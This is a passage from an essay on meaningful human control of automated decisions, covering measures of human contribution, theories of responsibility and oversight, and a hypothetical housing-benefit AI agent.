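One useful sign is whether the signer can give reasons that do not come from the machine. Rubel and colleagues discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a computer-generated score of his risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had also relied on independent factors, and it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was not laundering, since the court left the responsibility with the judge. They acknowledge that a judge might invent reasons to fit the score afterwards. Reasons written down before the judge sees the score would be better evidence.

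The questions below can have mixed answers in a single case. Vasquez could have seen the danger and braked, but she alone faced charges for a test that Uber had designed.

| Question | Sign of real accountability | Sign of laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Could the signer have found the fault? | The signer had the evidence, the skill and enough time | The signer saw a summary and a button |
| What happened to the last person who refused? | Someone examined the objection, and the person lost nothing | The person missed a target, or a superior approved the output anyway |
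| Can the signer explain the decision? | The signer gives reasons that rest on other evidence | The signer can only repeat the system's recommendation |
| Who decided on the staffing, the time and the tools? | Those people answer for their decisions too | Only the signer faces discipline or charges |
| What does the organisation explain after a failure? | Its own choices, and what it will change | That a person had approved the output |

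## Measuring how much of an output a person determined

Some researchers have tried to replace words such as "sufficient" and "meaningful" with a number for the human share of a result. Most of them use information theory, the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948.

### Bits and entropy

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Picking one of four equally likely pictures in a two-by-two grid gives 2 bits, because two such questions identify it ("Is it in the top row?" and "Is it on the left?"). In general, an event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, called its surprisal, so less likely events carry more information.

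Entropy is the average surprisal over all the possible outcomes. It measures how uncertain the outcome is beforehand:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

If an insurer pays half of its claims and refuses the rest, each decision has an entropy of 1 bit. If it pays 99 per cent of them, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, because anyone who guesses "paid" will nearly always be right.

Suppose someone has seen the software's recommendation, Y, but not the final decision, Z. Their remaining uncertainty about Z is the conditional entropy, H(Z|Y). Seeing Y reduced their uncertainty by H(Z) − H(Z|Y), which is the mutual information of Y and Z.

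### The share the machine leaves open

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after accounting for the machine's information:

Responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

In the full model, Y covers the data the machine collected, its analysis and the action it selected. The score is 0 if these determine the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of them.

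Suppose software recommends "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. A reviewer who always agrees scores 0, because the recommendation fully determines the outcome. A reviewer who reverses 5 per cent of the recommendations at random scores 29 per cent, because the recommendation leaves about 0.29 bits of the 1-bit outcome undetermined. The score is much higher than the override rate because rare, unpredictable reversals carry a lot of information, about 4.3 bits each.

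Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or not and leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed that the operator and the machine observe different features of the object, that the operator and the designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, and that the operator makes the best possible use of the machine's advice. The operator's share then depends mainly on the sensitivity of each, meaning how well they can tell targets from other objects. The share falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as sensitive. When both are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40 to 60 per cent if their sensitivity is good and 60 to 80 per cent if it is poor.

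Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since the operator may make the final decision and still hardly affect what happens. They also find that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same score. This is because the model leaves out time, and therefore also the case of an operator who does not respond.

The score is an average over many cases, so it gives little weight to a rare but important intervention. If a system's outputs are evenly split between two options and an operator overrules it once in 10,000 cases, to spare a hospital, the score is about 0.15 per cent.

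#### Students and rectangles

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model in two experiments with a total of 90 students. Each student judged whether a rectangle on a screen came from a group of longer or shorter ones, a task meant to represent sorting defective products from good ones. A red or green signal showed the software's classification. The researchers varied how much the two groups overlapped in length, which changed how well the students could do without help.

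Across six conditions, the average measured human share had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's prediction. But when students had a hard task and a good system to help them, the model predicted a human share of 12 per cent, while the actual share was 46 per cent in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. The students overestimated their own ability, and their extra influence meant that they told the groups apart less well than the system did alone.

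Like the override rate, the formula cannot distinguish interference from correction. If 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, spread evenly over "yes" and "no", a reviewer who reverses exactly the wrong ones scores 29 per cent, the same as one who reverses 5 per cent at random. An attentive reviewer who rightly agrees every time scores 0. A reviewer who tosses a coin scores 100 per cent, and one who always reverses the recommendation scores 0, because the recommendation still predicts the outcome perfectly.

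*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) divides the information about a result into what only the person supplies, what only the AI supplies, what both supply, and what arises only from the two together. This finer breakdown would credit attentive reviewers, since a reviewer who would have reached the same decision alone supplies shared information, while a rubber-stamper supplies none. To measure this, a company would need to record the reviewer's judgment before showing the AI's answer, which few approval systems do.

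### The share of a text that comes from the prompt

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from the human input instead. A language model gives a probability to each successive word or piece of a word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. The text's surprisal without the prompt is I(y), and with the prompt it is I(y|x). The difference is the information that the prompt *x* and the output *y* share, and the human contribution is its share of the total:

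φ = I(x;y) / I(y), where I(x;y) = I(y) − I(y|x)

If a text carries 1,000 bits without the prompt and 250 with it, the score is 75 per cent.

Xie and colleagues had models produce news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. The input was a complete human text to polish, a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. Scores generally fell from the first of these inputs to the last. In real ChatGPT conversations, a rewriting task scored 92.86 per cent and a creative writing task 16.14 per cent. When the prompt is unknown, a second version of the measure estimates the least a person must have contributed.

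Three annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of texts, and their majority verdict matched the measure's ranking in 95.93 per cent of pairs. This is weaker support than it seems, because the instructions gave annotators the measure's own definition of human contribution and the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. The result therefore shows that people can apply the definition, but not whether the definition is a good one.

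#### Eight meaningless codes

Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found an easy way to manipulate the score. They asked models to write a news article from its title and to include eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11". With one model, this raised the average score from 55 to 75 per cent, higher than the average for articles written from a summary of the key ideas. Such a code can be predicted only from the prompt, so the formula credits the person with almost all of the code's information.

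The score also depends on which prompt the evaluator sees. With one model, the same articles averaged 85 per cent human when the evaluator had the full prompt and 15 per cent when the codes were missing from it. Amin and colleagues show that this happens because the score averages over the parts of a text and gives more weight to surprising parts, so a serial number can count for more than a decisive argument in ordinary words.

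They point out that a method that relies only on the transcript cannot distinguish a prompt that a person typed from one pasted from another chatbot. If a machine could have written the prompt, the worst-case error of any such method is at least half of the contribution in question. The prompt logs that Chinese courts ask for have the same limitation, unless other evidence shows who composed the prompts.

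#### Ideas and goals instead of words

Newer measures are designed to come closer to what people value. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) presents a method that compares a document with what a model writes from the task description alone. The method extracts the document's content, such as its separate claims, and has a model rebuild the document from less and less of that content. The score is the share of the content that must be removed before the rebuilt text is no more surprising than the model's own attempt. A scientist who finds a flaw in a proof and lets a model write up the review gets credit for finding the flaw. In tests on news, peer reviews and essays, the method separated texts based on human ideas from those based on generic requests, and paraphrasing made little difference. However, it still rewards content for being unexpected, so a sound but conventional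 argument would score low, and an invented fact might score high.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) measures a person's contribution by counting decisions about goals. The paper's software breaks a conversation down into the requirements the result should meet and traces who introduced or influenced each one. In 638 real conversations, the models did only 11 to 26 per cent of the goal-shaping, but they contributed a larger share of the specific requirements and did nearly all of the execution. A user could supply 85 per cent of the goals for a picture and still own no copyright in it, because US law treats most goals as ideas, which copyright does not protect.

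These methods can give very different percentages for the same person, even when each is applied correctly. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses AI-assisted mathematics, argues that such a percentage has no stable meaning unless whoever uses it specifies what it measures. It adds that contributions can depend on each other, as when a person reformulates a problem, an AI proves an intermediate result, and the person uses that result to finish the proof.

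### One choice or 624

Xie and colleagues caution that selecting and editing AI output may matter for copyright, but their formula does not count choices made after the output appears. Such choices can be measured in bits, at least roughly. One example is Jason Allen's choice among the images returned by his 624 prompts, four per prompt.

If Allen looked at all 2,496 images and made one final choice, that choice carried at most log₂ 2,496, or about 11.3 bits. If he chose one image in every round and each choice steered the next round, he could have contributed up to 2 bits per round, or 1,248 bits in all. The second figure is about 110 times higher for the same number of images because every choice affects what comes later.

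The U.S. Copyright Office sees Allen's case as close to the first, describing him as choosing his favourite from the results. But he used Midjourney's variations feature, so at least some of his choices affected later images. Neither figure includes the wording of his prompts, which may have contributed much more.

Even 1,248 bits is only enough to store 156 letters of plain text, while a one-megabyte image file holds 8 million bits. This comparison understates Allen's contribution, because most of the file's bits record fine texture that no viewer would miss. A photographer who seats the sitter on the left instead of the right contributes 1 bit, as does someone who picks one of two nearly identical clouds, but a copyright examiner would care far more about the sitter's position.

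### Could the person have changed the result?

Another approach asks what would have happened if the person had acted differently. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility for a particular outcome as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action made the difference. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so each has a degree of 1/6. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments in which a version of this model predicted how people assign responsibility within groups better than simpler models did.

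Under this definition, an insurance manager who approves a wrongful refusal letter has a degree of 1 if the letter could not go out without that approval. The engineer whose rule produced the refusal may also have a degree of 1, since the degrees need not add up to 1. When two reviewers both approve an output, each has a degree of 1 if both approvals were required, and 1/2 if either was enough.

The manager's degree of responsibility is the same whether the manager studied the file or never opened it. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person could expect to bear given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle is loaded, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the loaded rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but if each thinks every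 rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A manager who knows only that 1 per cent of the letters are wrong has a degree of blame of 0.01 for each letter approved. A lawyer could argue for a much higher figure if the manager should have opened the file, but could hardly do so if the company gave the manager no access to it.

Douer and Meyer considered Chockler and Halpern's model but did not use it, because it assigns responsibility for a known outcome after the event, while designers need an average over future cases. Someone who always agrees with the machine has no responsibility under Douer and Meyer's entropy formula, but may have full responsibility for each decision under Chockler and Halpern's measure, which counts the power to refuse even when the person never uses it. Neither measure shows whether the person was attentive.

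Neither approach supplies a threshold. A regulator could require a human share of 20 per cent on Douer and Meyer's scale, but the mathematics gives no reason to choose 20 over 5 or 50. A company whose software outputs "yes" and "no" equally often could also reach 20 per cent by having staff reverse about 3 decisions in 100 at random. The score is safer for comparing designs before anyone has a reason to manipulate it. An engineer could use it to estimate whether giving a weapon's operator a separate camera would let the operator contribute information the machine lacks.

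## Whether one threshold can serve every case

Some philosophers and lawyers have tried to state what every kind of meaningful control has in common, rather than measure the human share of an output. Others doubt that there is a common feature. A hypothetical case helps to compare their answers. A city housing officer uses an AI agent that reads applications for housing benefit, looks up each applicant's income and rent, and drafts 200 letters refusing the benefit. The letters go out only after she approves them.

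### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone on a powerful drug may not respond to reasons at all, and a victim of brainwashing responds to someone else's reasons.

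Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for a machine and the people around it. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so it would act differently if those reasons, or the facts they depend on, were different. For example, if an applicant lost her job last week, the agent should not draft the refusal that would have been correct the week before. Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

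One person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose the engineers know that the agent often misreads irregular income but assume that the officer will catch the mistakes. The officer accepts that the decisions are hers but believes that the agent is reliable. Together they have the understanding that tracing requires, but neither has enough of it alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders.

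Their account does not require anyone to be present when the machine acts, and the reasons the machine tracks may be those of legislators or designers. An agent that applied the benefit rules faithfully could therefore be under meaningful human control even if nobody read the refusal letters, as long as someone understood the agent and accepted responsibility. Data protection law would still treat the refusals as solely automated.

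The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) thinks tracking is too strict a requirement for machines. A thermostat set to 72 degrees Fahrenheit is clearly under its owner's control, but it won't turn up the heat for a visiting colleague whose medical condition could make them fall ill in a cold room. In Wood's view, the owner has control but has forgotten the colleague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that they judge the whole arrangement, including the owner, who could have reset the thermostat. This reply is weaker if the owner can change the setting only early in the morning, as in a variant Wood describes, or if the machine is a weapon already in flight.

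In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) points out that reasons do not always favour a single answer. If the housing office can afford only one more emergency grant and two families have equally good claims, an agent could weigh every reason correctly and still have to pick one. Tracking does not settle which family should get the grant, or whether a machine should choose.

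### Four conditions for an overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the individual overseer. They start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and conclude that an effective overseer needs:

- causal power, meaning an available action that makes a real difference
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what to do about it
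- self-control, meaning the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive
- fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk

A stop button that does not work gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option". An overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, but may still be useless or harmful without fitting intentions. For example, a racist who oversees a university admissions system could use their override power to discriminate against applicants of colour.

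The housing officer could lose any of these while the software stayed the same. By the 150th file she may no longer be able to concentrate, and if her manager judges her by the number of cases she closes, she may start to care more about that number than about the applicants. Even making her accountable can weaken her oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may let doubtful outputs pass if they expect to have trouble explaining themselves.

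How much power and knowledge an overseer needs depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues therefore call the vagueness of words such as "sufficient" an essential feature of their definition, and do not specify how much is enough in any particular case.

### Many meanings and many roles

The philosopher Scott Robbins doubts that everyone who demands "meaningful human control" means the same thing by it. "Meaningful" may describe the control, the person (who must be qualified) or the matters that people should decide for themselves. The human may be the designer, the operator, the government or the person affected. For example, an applicant to the housing office has some control if she knows which documents would change the result. The control may be over the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the decision to use AI at all. Robbins wants to keep the phrase, but thinks engineers cannot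 design for it until someone works out which meanings apply to their system.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) shift the question to why the person is there, and they distinguish nine roles. The person may be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those affected, bear liability, slow the process down, or preserve a human job. They argue that policymakers err when they respond to a machine's weaknesses by adding a person without considering how the two will work together. They recommend that lawmakers regulate the person and machine together as a system.

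The housing officer needs different things for different roles. To correct errors, she needs the file and time to read it. To protect an applicant's dignity, she may need to talk to him. If her only role is to slow the agent down so that it can't issue thousands of refusals overnight, she can do that without reading anything.

### Two hundred letters

Like the insurer's manager, the officer can rewrite letters without reviewing decisions. Suppose she spends four minutes on each letter, or more than 13 hours in all, and never opens a file. US copyright law may then protect her wording, although her employer would normally own the rights. If the agent misread an applicant's income, the officer's changes make the letter kinder but don't correct the mistake.

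If she spends ten minutes on each file, or about 33 hours in all, finds every refusal correct and changes nothing, she has reviewed all 200 decisions without writing any of the letters. The table adds two more ways she could work.

| What the officer does | Is she an author under US copyright law? | Has she reviewed the decisions? | Which of the four conditions does she clearly lack? |
|---|---|---|---|
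| Rewrites every letter, opens no file | Yes, of her own wording | No | Knowledge |
| Checks every file, changes nothing | No | Yes, if she could have refused | None, if she stays attentive and wants to get the decisions right |
| Writes the agent's rules beforehand, reads no letters | No | No | Knowledge of the individual applicants |
| Approves all 200 in ten minutes | No | No | Knowledge, since she has three seconds for each |

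### Applying one field's test in another

In copyright, accepting a finished machine-made work does not make a person its author. If the law of war followed the same rule, an officer who approved a target proposed by software would not have controlled the attack. Armies could no longer satisfy the law just by clicking to approve a target, which would be an improvement. But thorough checking would not satisfy it either, so analysts would have to find every target themselves, even when the software was right. The rule would also rule out most autonomous weapons. An order to attack any tank in a certain valley within the next hour is much like a prompt, since it describes a kind of target and leaves the machine to find one.

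The rule would do the most damage after an unlawful strike, because the officer who approved the strike would have a defence if nobody was found to have controlled it. When a picture is found to have no author, the only consequence is that nobody owns it. The rule also does not count refusals as control. An officer who removes a school from a target list may save a hundred children, but would not meet the threshold because the officer originated nothing.

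Wood gives some reason to be suspicious of approval. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems that people offload their will to. His example of the first kind is an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can send it out only at night, when farmers and builders are at home, and has therefore thought about who might be harmed. An analyst who defers to a recommended target may not have thought about this at all, and may therefore have less control than the commander. However, Wood assumes that people who deploy weapons act in good faith, and the comparison depends on the commander planning carefully. A hurried commander could reuse yesterday's settings with as little thought as a hurried analyst gives to a recommendation.

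Applying a threshold in the opposite direction would make limits set in advance count as authorship. Someone could tell an image generator to make square seascapes without people or the colour red, leave it running overnight, and own ten thousand pictures by morning without having seen any of them. Clients who gave a painter a few restrictions would also count as authors.

Limits work for weapons because a commander can prevent harm by ruling out certain outcomes. An author, however, has to decide what the work is like, and has decided very little by giving an instruction that ten thousand different seascapes would satisfy. A more specific limit can determine a feature of the result, and Guan would credit such limits if they are perceptible in the finished work.

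The housing officer who writes the agent's rules would therefore not be the author of its letters, but she might still have to answer for them. Baum and colleagues argue that people who set an agent's limits owe an explanation for what it does, even when they are not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions.

### Different purposes

The housing case is the best argument against a common threshold. The officer who rewrites the letters passes only the copyright test, while the officer who checks the files passes only the data protection test. If the two laws required different amounts of the same kind of control, anyone who passed the stricter test would also pass the easier one. The laws therefore require different kinds of control.

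The problem with this argument is that it applies within laws as well as between them. A single benefit refusal calls for someone to catch errors, treat the applicant as an individual and answer for the result. If every purpose needed its own threshold, the office would need three for each refusal letter. In practice these purposes overlap, since an officer who cannot open the file cannot find the error, respond to the applicant's circumstances or explain the decision honestly. The argument therefore justifies separating authorship from oversight, but it gives much less support to the claim that the various kinds of oversight have nothing in common.

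### Vague words and ambiguous ones

Others accept that "meaningful" has no sharp boundary but deny that this matters. People use the words "evening" and "night" even though nobody can name the minute when one becomes the other, and military lawyers likewise apply the rule against "excessive" harm to civilians. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control*, treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needs a shared definition. On this view, ten minutes with a benefit file is clearly a review and one second clearly is not, and the hard cases in between do not make the concept incoherent.

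That is a good answer to the complaint that the phrase is vague, or has borderline cases, but Robbins's complaint is that it is ambiguous, or has several meanings. The officer who checks every file and changes nothing is clearly a reviewer and clearly not an author. If two people mean different things by "control", arguing about where the line falls won't help them, but they can solve that problem by saying which decision they mean and who is supposed to control it.

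Vagueness has its own drawback, because an organisation can exploit it gradually. If the housing office cut the time for each file from ten minutes by one second a week, no single cut would turn the review into a formality, but after eleven and a half years there would be no review left. Lawmakers deal with similar problems by drawing a somewhat arbitrary line, such as a speed limit, or by leaving the decision to judges. The Amsterdam court could decide whether Uber's reviewers had done enough, but no court regularly decides such questions for air defence crews, so a vague standard that diplomats agree on for them may never become more precise.

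### Testing results

A more radical proposal is to ignore human involvement and test whether the decisions are right. An applicant who qualifies for housing benefit presumably cares more about getting it than about who looked at the file. Human review can also make decisions less accurate. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues* suggests that if software could land an aircraft using a hundred variables that no pilot could combine, switching off the pilots' controls might be safest.

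Testing an agent's results together can also reveal problems that reviewing one case at a time would miss. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, a research leader's agent has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week most of the declined meetings are with students who need supervision. An agent could similarly refuse benefits mostly to people with irregular work, with a plausible reason in each file, and a reviewer would notice the pattern only by looking at all 200 refusals together.

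But a good average does little for the person whose case was decided wrongly. If 8 of the 200 refusals are mistaken, an auditor who rechecks 50 at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. On average the auditor will find only two, and the other six families will go without the benefit unless the office does more.

A system can also get the right results for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well until it was tested on a husky in the snow. A benefits agent that relied on postcodes could likewise pass every test until a neighbourhood changed. Mitchell and colleagues add that no one can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that testing many of them costs more than most organisations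 can afford.

Sometimes there is no correct result to test against. In a case like Kozlovski's, with two equally deserving families and one grant, either choice is defensible, but the losing family can reasonably ask that someone consider its claim and be able to explain the decision. Some legal scholars also argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be subject to the same judgment. The housing officer could lose her job and need the benefit herself, but the agent could not.

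Judging results instead of oversight would require major changes to both copyright law and the law of war. In *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing* (1903), the US Supreme Court warned judges against assessing artistic merit, so the quality of a picture cannot show that a person made it. A commander who bombs a village without checking who is there breaks the law even if, by luck, everyone in it turns out to be an enemy fighter. Results are better used to test whether a form of oversight works than to replace it.

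### Common conditions at different levels

The remaining position is that all oversight needs the same few things in different amounts. Its main attraction is that it explains why lawyers in such different fields all reject oversight by someone who approves an output without the knowledge or power to do anything else. Sterz and colleagues' conditions also fit how oversight fails, because plenty of one does not make up for the absence of another. For example, knowing every detail of a file does not give an officer oversight if they cannot stop the letter.

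Some evidence suggests that how much knowledge and influence an overseer needs depends on the purpose of the oversight. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with a drone's crash than participants who had one. The paper concludes that overseers need real knowledge and influence if their purpose is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, but that limited knowledge and influence may matter less if it is mainly to improve performance.

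Copyright does not fit this scheme because the conditions are for people who are supposed to prevent bad outcomes, and authors usually don't have that responsibility. Whether the officer who rewrote the letters is an author does not depend on what she knew about the applicants or intended towards them.

A more serious difficulty is that the conditions do not set an actual level. Two regulators could agree that an overseer needs "sufficient" knowledge and still disagree about every real case. Tying the level to the stakes helps, but it seems to require the most review where there may be no time for any, as when a missile is seconds away from a ship. In that case, people have to gain the knowledge and use the power earlier, by testing the system and setting limits on it.

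One way to set the level of human control is to start strict and require people to justify exceptions. *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021) reports that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose this for weapons. Their default allows only low levels of autonomy, and a weapon may have more only if it is on a list of exceptions that states have agreed. States would find it hard to agree on such a list, but a national regulator could do something similar for housing benefit.

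The office would then have to check every file unless the regulator had exempted that type of refusal. It might get an exemption for unsigned applications, because a missing signature is easy to verify and the applicant can sign and resubmit the form the same week. An exemption should be much harder to get for refusals that could cause a family to lose its home. An audit showing few errors would not be enough to justify one, because the family would still need someone who could explain the decision and change it in time.
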